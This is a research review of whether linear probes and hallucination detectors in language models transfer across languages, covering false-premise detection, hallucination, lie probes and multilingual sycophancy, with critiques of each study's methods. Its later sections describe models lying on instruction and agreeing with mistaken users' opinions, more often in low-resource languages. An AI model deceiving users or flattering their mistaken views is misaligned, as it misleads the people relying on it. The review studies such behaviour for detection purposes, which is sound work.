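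The formula used to fit the map W weakens the researchers' conclusion that it captures a real geometric relationship between languages. They fitted W on about 480 pairs, but a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so W has nearly 13 million entries. With so few pairs, many different matrices fit the training data perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest entries overall. In effect, this matrix approximates a new Khmer question as a weighted mixture of the Khmer training questions and returns the same mixture of their English translations.

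This matters because the English probe learned from those same English questions. If w is the list of the probe's weights, its score for the projected question, leaving aside the constant, is

(xW) · w = x · v, with v = X_target⁺ (X_source w).

The term X_source w contains the English probe's scores on its own training questions. The vector v is therefore the linear probe one would get by training directly on the Khmer hidden states with those scores as targets. The scores closely follow the true labels because the English probe was fitted to those labels. So the procedure amounts to training a Khmer probe on labels carried over from English. As one would expect, it does about as well as an ordinary Khmer probe.

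It would do so even if the Khmer signal had no fixed geometric relation to the English one. The high accuracy shows that Khmer hidden states carry a readable signal, but not that this signal is a rotated or stretched version of the English one. A stricter test would fit W on translated text that the probe had never seen. Xiao and colleagues suggest making the method scale by computing the matrices in advance from larger translated collections, which would also provide this stricter test.

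An experiment by Ahmad and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They fitted a similar unrestricted map on 750 pairs of translated claims and applied it inside a running model, so the model's later layers had to use the result. The average AUROC of the model's true/false verdicts outside English fell from 0.820 to 0.786. This kind of map worked well enough for Xiao and colleagues' probes, but here its output was not a usable substitute for the English hidden state.

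The distinction matters less for building a detector. Linear projection needs translations but no labels in the target language. Xiao and colleagues propose a system that identifies the user's language, projects the hidden state into whichever language works best for it, and runs that language's probe.

### Low-resource languages as source and as target

Transfer was also asymmetric. Probes trained on English or Chinese did worse on Khmer, while probes trained on Khmer did about as well on other languages as on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues infer that high-resource languages contain the features that distinguish true from false premises in low-resource languages, but not the reverse.

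The same asymmetry can arise when two languages share a direction and neither has features that the other lacks, if the signal in one language is weaker and offset. In a made-up example, English questions with true premises lie at 3 along this direction and those with false premises lie at −3, with the English probe's threshold at 0. Khmer questions with true premises lie at 3 and those with false premises lie at 1, with the Khmer probe's threshold at 2. The English probe classifies every Khmer question as having a true premise and is right half the time, while the Khmer probe classifies every English question correctly.

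Text length may partly explain a weaker signal. Within English, Bürger and colleagues found that the squared component of a statement's representation along the general truth direction was roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens in the statement, although the data were noisy. Tokenizers usually split Khmer and Lao into more tokens than the equivalent English, so the signal at the last token could be smaller even if the model represents the content equally well. No one appears to have tested this across languages.

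More surprisingly, Khmer probes did better on other languages than on Khmer after linear projection. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization and attribute it to denoising. In their view, English hidden states contain many details irrelevant to the task, such as specifics of syntax, and projecting the states into the more compact Khmer space removes these details.

Their evidence is two measures of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. Effective dimensionality is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. The participation ratio is

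(Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴,

where σᵢ² is proportional to the variance along direction i. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions, and is smaller if a few directions dominate.

| Hidden states | Effective dimensionality | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English, original | 116 | 26.26 |
| English, projected to Khmer | 87 | 19.29 |
| Khmer, original | 103 | 15.93 |
| Khmer, projected to English | 97 | 18.07 |

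English becomes more compact after projection, but the participation ratio moves towards that of the destination language in both directions, as expected from a map designed to imitate that language. Effective dimensionality also falls in both directions, even though English is the noisier space according to the explanation. Neither measure distinguishes irrelevant detail from information about the premise.

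A simpler explanation follows from the algebra of linear projection. A Khmer probe applied to projected English is equivalent to a new probe trained on English hidden states, with target values taken from the Khmer probe. It should therefore be nearly as accurate as an ordinary English probe, which is more accurate than a Khmer probe on Khmer. Denoising would add to this explanation only if the projected version beat the ordinary English probe at the same layer, or if deleting the same number of dimensions at random did not help as much.

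Results from Qwen2.5-14B also fit the denoising account poorly. Thai (88.3%) and Malay (88.6%) scored highest when the researchers projected them into the Chinese space and used a Chinese probe. Khmer (88.2%) scored highest with a Malay probe, and Lao (86.6%) with a Thai one. In all four cases, the best score came from moving towards a language with more training text. But each score is the best of many combinations of layer and probe, so small advantages over a language's own probe may be due to chance.

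### What the probe detects and what the model answers

A probe can detect a false premise that the model ignores in its answer. Xiao and colleagues tested whether models could use this kind of information if someone pointed it out. They put questions with false premises to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first as they stood and then with a hint that the premise might be false. The figures are the share of questions that each model handled correctly:

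| Language | 7B | 7B with hint | 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 36.1% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Thai | 19.7% | 32.7% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Indonesian | 22.4% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 72.8% |
| Malay | 19.0% | 37.4% | 55.8% | 73.5% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

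The hint helped in every language, most of all for the smaller model in Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models underuse the information in their hidden states. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the hint came from the researchers rather than a probe and was always correct. A model that became more likely to reject any question would also have improved. Ruling this out would require giving the same hint with valid questions and counting how often the model wrongly rejected them.

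The hint also helped little in the languages where the model did worst. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between English and Khmer grew from 22 points to 30. An English probe classifies Khmer questions with 79% accuracy in a model of that size, yet the model handled only about one in nine Khmer questions correctly even with the hint. The model may be limited by its ability to write an adequate answer in Khmer. If so, a better detector would mainly be useful for warning the user or withholding the answer.

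Ahmad and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers more directly, by asking for a verdict of true or false that they could score in the same way as a probe. Across eight models, probes trained separately in each language had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in seven other languages. The models' own verdicts scored 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The verdicts fell short of the probes by 0.066 in English and 0.086 elsewhere, so most of the shortfall is not due to language. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims, and the claims cover a narrow range, with 573 of the 1,500 about whether two cities are twinned.

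### Fine-tuning on translated questions

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether training could bring the model's representations of different languages closer together. They had GPT-4o translate the English questions from SeaRefuse, then used the translations to fine-tune models to translate between two languages, for example from Khmer to English. The training data contained no answers and did not indicate which questions were answerable. They then trained and tested probes on the fine-tuned models as before.

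In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on Khmer–English translation raised the best layer's average accuracy on questions with true and false premises by 2.3 points, to 88%. Accuracy also rose for languages that were not in the training pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than ten points. Transfer had been poor in those layers, so the fine-tuning seems to have made the representations of different languages more alike near the output.

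On SeaRefuse, where accuracy was already high, the same Khmer–English training changed accuracy in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese by less than half a percentage point each, with a slight drop in Vietnamese. Accuracy in Chinese rose by 2.3 points, from 93.6% to 95.9%, although the training included no Chinese. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms tied to the model's strongest language, but the experiment does not test this. Fine-tuning on translations of ordinary sentences would show whether the gains depend on unanswerable questions. It is also unclear whether the gains affect users, because the researchers measured probe accuracy on the fine-tuned models, not the quality of the models' answers.

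### German, Catalan and the 2024 comparison of 16 languages

Bürger and colleagues appear to have been the first to show truth probes transferring between languages, in the revised version of their 2024 paper. According to a brief description by Xiao and colleagues, probes trained on English generalized to some extent to German statements. German is an easy case because it is a high-resource language, is closely related to English, and shares the Latin alphabet and many names with it. Success on German is therefore weak evidence that probes would transfer to languages such as Khmer or Lao, although failure would have been strong evidence against a shared signal.

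Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, covered more languages but did not test whether a probe trained in one language works in another. They used Google Translate to translate Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and a set of hotel reviews into 15 languages. In three Qwen and two Gemma models, they trained a separate probe for each language and tested it in that same language. The scores therefore show only how well probes can detect truth within each language.

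In the largest models, probes on the city statements were 97% to 99% accurate in English, French, German, Spanish and Indonesian. In Gemma-7B, accuracy was 81% in Burmese, 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya. The amount of training text does not fully explain these differences, since accuracy was also only 76% in Chinese, which the researchers count as high-resource.

Many of the low-resource scores are below 50%, which a missing signal cannot explain. Probes on Qwen-7B were 39% accurate in Tamil, and those on Qwen-0.5B were 33% accurate in Burmese. With about 300 test statements, a probe that guessed should nearly always score within about six points of 50%. A likely cause is that the statements come in pairs. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, so if Li and colleagues split the statements at random, most test statements had their opposite in the training set.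 A probe that had learned to associate Lyon with "true" in training would then get the false statement about Lyon wrong.

In an extreme case of this systematic error, the wording-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* scored 0.00 when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem, at least in their analysis of dimensionality, by keeping each question and its counterpart on the same side of the split.

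Li and colleagues also compared the weights of their probes. On the hotel reviews in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes had a cosine above 0.6 with the English probe in most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya typically stayed below 0.3. They saw similar patterns in the city statements. But a probe that does no better than guessing has weights that largely reflect noise, so its cosine with any other probe will be low whether or not the languages share a truth direction. A cosine below 0.3 also isn't necessarily negligible. Ahmad and colleagues point out that two arbitrary directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for this model's 2,048-dimensional hidden states.

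In the Catalan study, *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) changed 1,000 facts in Ǎguila-7B, a model for English, Spanish and Catalan, by altering its weights. An edit might make the model associate a musician with the piano instead of the guitar. They made the edits in one language and then looked for traces of them in the other. To do this, they trained a small classifier on the outputs of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to tell statements with the new fact from statements with the original one.

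The best heads scored between 78% and 82% for all four combinations of editing language and test language. Tamayo and colleagues take this as evidence that attention heads encode information in a partly language-independent way. However, they trained and tested each classifier within a single language, so the results don't show whether a probe transfers between languages. A classifier could also succeed by recognizing which statement was true before the edit, since that separates the two groups equally well. Repeating the measurement on the unedited model would show how much the edit contributed. The reported scores are also for the best of all the model's heads, and they include only facts whose edits had carried over to the test language. English and Catalan share an alphabet and most proper names, and edits carried over less well when a name was tokenized differently in the two languages.

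### Limits of translated data and probes

Except for SeaRefuse, these datasets began in English. Translating them keeps the content the same across languages, which a fair comparison needs, but it also limits the tests to facts that English-language sources covered. A model might have learned many facts about Cambodia that appear only in Khmer text, and the translated datasets would not test for them.

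Translation can also damage the statements. Ahmad and colleagues used claims made from templates, and in Polish the inserted names keep their dictionary form even where the grammar requires a different ending. Faults can also arise after translation. They initially ran one model with a faulty tokenizer that deleted all non-Latin script, so the model received the same empty prompt for every Chinese claim. Its AUROC in Chinese was 0.501, as expected from a model with no knowledge of Chinese, and rose to 0.855 with the correct tokenizer.

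Even with a perfectly translated dataset, we would not know what the probe has learned. A question about a person who does not exist contains an unfamiliar name, and a question with a false premise combines things that rarely occur together. A probe could detect these unusual features in many languages even if they don't affect whether the model declines to answer. Xiao and colleagues did not test this by steering the model along the directions they found.

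The datasets' labels also limit what these probes can learn. A question is labeled "unknown" if it has a false premise or concerns something invented, and "known" if an answer exists, even one too obscure for the model to know. Translations keep the original labels, so a question labeled "known" in English is also labeled "known" in Lao. But the model may know the answer in one language and not the other, and a probe trained on these labels cannot learn where this happens. Learning that would require labels based on whether the model answers correctly in each language.

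## Do detectors of hallucination and lying carry over, and why do the studies disagree?

Researchers build a hallucination detector by labeling a model's answers as right or wrong and training a classifier to predict the wrong ones from the model's internal state. Studies disagree about how well these detectors carry over between languages. In some, a detector trained on English does nearly as well in a second language as one trained on that language, while in others it does little better than guessing.

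### Strong within each language, weak when trained on English

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) questioned four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. In three sets of about 2,500 questions each, the models had to name a place's capital, country or official language. Two other sets contained multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities, in all of the languages except Urdu.

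On the factual questions, an answer counted as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer. The researchers took features from the model's final layer at the first token of the answer, either from its attention component or from its fully connected component. They fed these to a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, so the detector was not a linear probe. They trained it in three ways: on the test language, on English alone, and on all the languages together. These are the averages over the four models for questions about capitals, using the attention features:

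| Language | Correct answers | AUROC, trained on the same language | AUROC, trained on English | AUROC, trained on all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Detectors trained in the test language lose much less performance across languages than the models do when answering questions. From English to Urdu, the models' accuracy falls by 51 points and the detector's AUROC by only 10. Datta and colleagues summarize such comparisons by dividing the first drop by the second, which here gives a ratio of about five. This overstates the difference, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but almost no correct answers when the task is to name capitals. Relative to guessing, the models lose two thirds of their accuracy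 and the detector loses a third of its AUROC above 0.5, so the detector is more robust by a factor of about two.

The researchers suggest that detecting is easier than answering because it only requires choosing between two options, while answering requires choosing the right token from a whole vocabulary. In support, they found that the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was far less certain of its first token in Urdu than in English (entropy of 1.762 against 0.325 on the capitals questions), while the detectors' uncertainty changed little between languages.

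The English-trained detector does much worse. Its AUROC is 22% lower in German than in English, and 35% lower in Urdu. Compared with same-language detectors, its AUROC is 16% to 26% lower. These percentages understate the drop because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The English-trained detector beats guessing by only half as much as the same-language detector does in German, and by a tenth as much in Urdu.

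On questions about countries, an English-trained detector scored 0.83 on English but only 0.62 on German, while a German-trained detector scored 0.88 on German. German has plenty of training text and is closely related to English, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the poor transfer.

Training on all the languages together brings the scores on capitals back to within 0.03 of the same-language baselines, which is useful to anyone who has labels in every language. The result is less informative about whether the languages share a signal, because the training data included labels from each test language, and a network with 256 hidden units could learn a separate rule for each language.

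In the other languages, the English-trained detector mostly loses the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than ranking them in reverse. Its AUROC scores are mostly a little above 0.5, and the lowest for any single model in the table's experiment is 0.41, for the smaller Mistral model in Urdu. Datta and colleagues illustrate the failure with a made-up example of full reversal, in which correct answers lie on one side of a line in English and on the opposite side in Urdu. An English-trained detector would then rank nearly every pair of answers the wrong way round, and its AUROC would be close to 0.

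On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the English-trained detector lost only 3% to 10% of the same-language AUROC. On science questions in Hindi, for example, it scored 0.62, while a Hindi-trained detector scored 0.69. The losses were small partly because some same-language baselines were already low. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's Bengali detector scored 0.51, barely above the chance level of 0.5. But in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the Bengali baseline was 0.75 and the English-trained detector still reached 0.73.

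The answer format is a likely reason for the difference. The prompts required a letter from A to D in every language, so the first answer token was normally the same Latin letter in Bengali as in English. The answer to a question about a capital city instead begins with part of a name, usually in another script. The final layer's state is used to predict the next token, so it should be more similar across languages when that token is the same.

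### English and Arabic in six models

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared only two languages but found large differences between models. It used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, in English and in a hand-corrected Arabic translation. Of these, 193 were kept for testing. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 91% of a sample of 180.

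Their detector did not receive the hidden states themselves. It received numbers that describe how much the hidden state changes from one sampled layer to the next, similar numbers for the model's attention patterns, and measures of how confident the model was in each token. A neural network with two hidden layers then classified the answer. The researchers also tested detectors trained on HalluScore, a separate set of questions written in Arabic. This provides a useful control, because it changes the questions while keeping the language the same. Each score in the table is an average over six training runs:

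| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | HalluScore to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.701 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Allam-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.444 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
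| Silma-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.439 |

With 193 test questions, each score is uncertain by roughly ±0.07 to 0.09, however closely the training runs agree. The differences for Phi-4-mini and the drops from English to Arabic for Aya and Qwen are therefore too small to interpret. Silma's drop from 0.789 to 0.433 is far too large to be chance.

The HalluScore column helps explain the two worst results. In Silma, a detector trained on different Arabic questions worked almost as well as the baseline, while one trained on the English versions of the same questions failed, so language was the problem. In Allam, the detector trained on different Arabic questions also failed, so the English-trained detector may have failed for reasons unrelated to language.

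Aya's English-trained detector works in Arabic, but its Arabic-trained detector loses 0.256 in English. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry between English and Khmer for false premises, so detectors may not generally transfer better towards high-resource languages.

Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on one group of features at a time, which shows that Silma's failure comes from the hidden-state features. With only those features, the English-trained detector scored 0.324 on Arabic, clearly below chance. With only attention and token confidence, it scored 0.753, close to the Arabic baseline. Some of Silma's internal signs of hallucination therefore carry over from English to Arabic, but the hidden-state changes that indicate a hallucination in English tend to indicate a correct answer in Arabic.

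The paper's summaries do not always match its tables. Its results section describes transfer between languages as worse than the baseline in every model, but Phi-4-mini lost nothing from English to Arabic. It also names Phi-4-mini and Aya as the models that transfer best, while the conclusion names Phi-4-mini and Ministral, even though Ministral lost 0.16 in that direction.

Hidden-state features are often the strongest group within one language, but attention features did better between languages on average over the six models, with 0.64 against 0.58 from English to Arabic and 0.58 against 0.54 from Arabic to English. These averages do not support the paper's further conclusion that hidden-state features are the most transferable.

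### Translated answers and mixed Hindi and English

Two more studies report high scores outside English, but neither is a clean test of transfer. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) uses a much more elaborate detector, which computes statistics of the hidden state at 32 points through the model's depth, processes them with a small transformer, and combines six classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated two English question sets, HaluEval and TriviaQA, into French, Bengali and Amharic. On HaluEval, the detector's AUROC with Mistral-7B was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. On TriviaQA, AUROC was about the same in English and French and 0.01 to 0.03 lower in the other two languages.

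Alvi and colleagues describe this as generalization across languages without language-specific fine-tuning. That is accurate for the language model, which they left unchanged, but they do not say that they trained the detector only on English. If they trained it on labels in each test language, the scores are same-language baselines. The scores would then be consistent with Datta and colleagues' finding that a detector can work in a low-resource language when it is trained on labels in that language.

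The detector also classified ready-made answers, not answers generated by the model whose hidden states it read. For TriviaQA, the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. A classifier could rely on any difference in style between the two sources, and some of that difference would remain after translation. A wording-only baseline like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* would show how much of the 0.98 this difference accounts for.

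The second study, Singh's (2026) *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, covers Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Singh gave three models a passage and a question about it in Hindi, English or Hinglish. Singh made the Hinglish versions from the 2,242 Hindi items, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a dictionary while keeping the Hindi grammar. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer.

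Singh trained linear probes on every layer, at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. On Hinglish, probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939, and probes trained on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991. The Hindi-trained probes scored higher than the English-trained ones in all six combinations of model and token position. On average, they even scored 0.017 higher than probes trained on Hinglish.

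The Hindi-trained probes had a considerable advantage because the Hinglish questions were rewritten from their training questions. A probe could learn to associate a particular passage or question with a wrong answer, then use that association to classify the Hinglish version correctly. Some of the English items also come from the same parallel dataset as the Hindi ones.

Another odd result is that English-trained probes scored higher on Hinglish than the best English probes did on English, where their AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. This suggests that faithful and unfaithful answers were unusually easy to separate in the Hinglish data. Mistral-7B answered 60.9% of the English questions faithfully, but fewer than 1% of the Hindi and Hinglish ones, which is at most 22 answers in each. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 81.5% in English to 3.3% in Hindi and 5.9% in Hinglish.

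Those rates are very low for questions whose answers are in the passage. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since a correct answer written in English shares no words with a Hindi reference answer. If this happened often, the probe may have learned to predict which language the model would answer in. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would settle this. The Llama-3.1-8B results are the best evidence for now, because about 24% of its Hindi and Hinglish answers counted as faithful. Its English-trained probes scored 0.898 on Hinglish before the answer and 0.924 after it.

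### Lying

Hallucination detectors look for any wrong answer, whether or not it is a lie. There is little direct multilingual evidence on lying. *Rift* (2026), a single-author study, reports that a lie probe transferred perfectly from English to four other languages, but it used small models and few facts.

A perfect score at detecting lies needs a control for the instructions used to produce them. Researchers commonly make a model lie by giving it a role to play or telling it to deceive. If only the dishonest examples contain such an instruction, a probe can separate them from the honest ones perfectly by detecting the instruction. It could do the same in other languages, since a translated instruction keeps its meaning.

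Keeping the role constant and varying only the honesty of the answers would fix this. For instance, a model could play a character who lies about geography but tells the truth about chemistry. A lie probe should then respond only to the geography answers, while a probe that detects role-play would respond to both. The small number of facts is also a problem, because a probe trained and tested on the same facts can learn which answers are wrong.

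In *Rift*, steering with the same direction failed, so it remains unclear whether lying has a shared cause inside the model or only a shared correlate that probes can detect.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design. The table compares the three hallucination studies that tested a detector in a language or mixture it was not trained on with the experiments on false premises by Xiao and colleagues:

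| Study | What the classifier reads | Classifier | What the labels record | Transfer from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Hidden states at each layer, last question token | Linear | Whether the question has a true premise | Good in middle layers, weakest for Khmer |
| Datta and colleagues | Final layer, first answer token | One hidden layer | Whether the model's answer is correct | Close to guessing on capitals, except in German |
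| Alansari and colleagues | Changes between layers, attention, token confidence | Two hidden layers | Whether the model's answer is correct | From no loss to below chance |
| Singh | Hidden states at each layer, last prompt or answer token | Linear | Whether the answer matches the reference | 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish |

Alansari and colleagues favour one possible explanation, the mix of languages in a model's training data, because detectors transferred worst in Allam and Silma, the two Arabic-focused models. But Allam's detector also failed to transfer between two sets of Arabic questions, and Silma's attention features transferred well. The detector for Aya, a multilingual model, failed to transfer from Arabic to English.

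The training mix also cannot explain why the other studies disagree, because they used some of the same models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Singh found good transfer to Hinglish, and Xiao and colleagues found good transfer to several languages. But in the same model, Datta and colleagues' English-trained detector scored 0.53 on Hindi questions about capitals.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer peaked in the middle layers and had declined by the final layer. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer, because earlier research on hallucination detection had found no gain from other layers. That research did not compare how well layers transfer between languages, and a layer can work as well as any other within one language but be among the worst for transfer.

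The choice of token could further weaken transfer between languages, because the first answer token reveals much about which answer the model is giving. A detector could learn that answers beginning with a certain piece of a name are usually wrong, which would not help in a language with different names. This would also fit the much smaller losses on multiple-choice questions. When Datta and colleagues averaged the features over up to ten answer tokens in the three smaller models, English-trained detectors still scored only 0.58 or 0.59 on capitals in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The extra tokens are also in the output language and from the final layer, so this does not test the middle layers.

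In one of Singh's experiments, however, the best English-trained probe for Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the answer was at layer 27 of 28, and it scored 0.934 on Hinglish. If the labels are sound, late layers do not always prevent transfer.

The type of classifier also matters. A constant offset c between languages cannot lower a linear probe's AUROC, because it adds the same amount, w · c, to every score. A non-linear detector offers no such guarantee. In the earlier two-dimensional example of an offset, true and false English statements had a first coordinate of 1 and −1, while those in the second language had 3 and 1. Here are two tiny networks that read only this coordinate, x:

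f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1)

g(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

| Statement | x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, true | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| English, false | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second language, true | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second language, false | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both networks separate the English statements perfectly. In the second language, f gives every statement the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, while g ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. The English data give no reason to prefer either network because they include no statements near x = 3.

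Datta and colleagues' detectors could have failed in this way, because they had a hidden layer and the paper does not describe normalizing each language separately. An offset alone could explain the low AUROC scores, so the scores do not show that the signal has a different direction in Hindi or Urdu.

The same explanation does not work for Silma. Alansari and colleagues rescaled each feature separately in English and in Arabic so that its values followed the same bell curve, which removes any constant offset between the languages. Silma's hidden-state features still ranked Arabic answers backwards.

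The detector's features measure how much a hidden state changes between layers and discard most of the information about the direction of the change, so this result does not imply that Silma's truth direction reverses between languages. A model could represent truth identically in two languages and still process a wrong answer differently in each, for example by changing its state more in the late layers when it writes Arabic.

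The last, and perhaps most important, difference between the studies is how they labeled questions. Xiao and colleagues gave a question the same label in every language, whereas Datta and colleagues let the label depend on the model's answer, so the same question could be a success in English and a hallucination in Hindi. In one of their examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

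In such a case, the model has stored the fact but fails to produce it in Hindi. Suppose its hidden states contain a signal, shared across all languages, that it has stored Irion County's capital. An English-trained detector that picked up this signal would predict a correct answer in Hindi, and the prediction would be scored as an error because the Hindi answer was wrong. The more often this happens, the worse a perfectly shared signal would appear to transfer. The four models answered 77% of the questions about capitals correctly in English and 32% in Hindi, so this could affect a large share of the questions.

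Marking errors add to the problem. Datta and colleagues checked 50 answers about capitals in each language by hand and found that their automatic marking was right for 90% in English but only 80% to 82% in the other languages, mostly because it rejected correct answers that were spelled differently. A detector trained on Hindi can learn which names the marking tends to reject, but one trained on English cannot.

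The training mix is the weakest of these explanations, since the same model produced both good and bad transfer. Because of the other differences, the result from Datta and colleagues is weak evidence about whether languages share an honesty signal, though it is still a fair warning about deploying their detector outside English. The high scores on Hinglish are equally weak evidence for a shared signal, because questions were repeated and the labels are doubtful.

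### The experiment that would decide

The quickest way to resolve the conflict is to repeat Datta and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which three of the four studies in the table used. The experiment's factual questions are translations of one another, so the model's answers to the same question can be compared across five languages. The rerun would save hidden states at every layer, both at the last token of the question and at the first token of the answer.

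Researchers would train a linear probe and the original 256-unit network on English at each layer, test them on the other languages, and compare both with baselines trained and tested on the same language. They would keep all translations of a question together in either the training set or the test set, and run the network with and without mean shifting. The means used for shifting should come from other text, because the share of wrong answers differs so much between the languages.

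In Hindi, for example, each probe would be scored against two sets of labels. One would record whether the model answered the question correctly in Hindi, and the other whether it answered the same question correctly in English. People fluent in each language should check the marking, at least for the test questions.

If the linear probe transfers well in the middle layers, the original failure came from the choice of layer or classifier. If mean shifting restores the network's performance at the final layer, an offset caused the failure. If the English-trained probe predicts the English labels well but the Hindi labels badly, the model has a shared signal for knowledge, and the Hindi errors arise when it expresses that knowledge. This last result would limit the practical use of English-trained detectors, because people using the model in Hindi need a warning about the answer they receive.

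If the probe fails at every layer with both sets of labels, but probes trained on Hindi succeed, then the signal for a model's own errors differs between the two languages. That would make it unlike the signal for false premises, which Xiao and colleagues found to transfer in the same model.

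## Is the tendency to agree with the user shared across languages?

Models give in to mistaken users more readily in some languages than in others, and in some models the difference is large. It is not known whether the internal signals behind this behaviour also differ by language. Working in English, researchers have found directions in hidden states that predict and influence sycophancy, but nobody appears to have tested one in a second language. Most of the multilingual evidence is therefore about behaviour, and the two main studies seem at first to contradict each other.

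### Agreement with opinions in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on 1.1 million cases in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. For example, one user has started eating only meat and asks whether plants aren't mostly toxic. The researchers wrote an agreeing reply and a reply that disagrees or declines, then translated the whole set from English into 37 other languages.

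The models didn't write anything themselves. The researchers instead computed how likely each model found the two replies:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the user's message and y is a reply of N tokens, t₁ to t_N. Dividing by N keeps a reply from scoring lower just because it is long. A case counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scores higher. This method avoids grading free text in languages the models write badly.

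| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. Every model agreed with the user most often in these languages. Agreement was higher than in high-resource languages by 11.1 points for Llama, 29.2 for Mistral and 36.4 for Sarvam-M. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did about as well in the mostly South Asian low-resource group as in the high-resource one.

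Part of the increase may come from poor comprehension. A model that understood nothing would choose between the replies more or less at random and score near 50%. Qwen's actual score of 45.2% would result if it understood a fifth of the cases, behaved in those as it does in high-resource languages, and guessed the rest. Shah and colleagues found that the gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones (19.8 and 18.2 points for Qwen), and concluded that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most. But poor comprehension would produce the same pattern.

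Shah and colleagues report that several models agreed with more than 70% of the safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But that 50% baseline assumes that the two replies would be equally likely if the user's opinion had no effect. In the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats much of the user's wording, and language models tend to assign high probability to repeated text. A useful control would be to score the same two replies after a user states the opposite opinion. If the model's preference switched, that would suggest sycophancy rather than a bias towards familiar wording.

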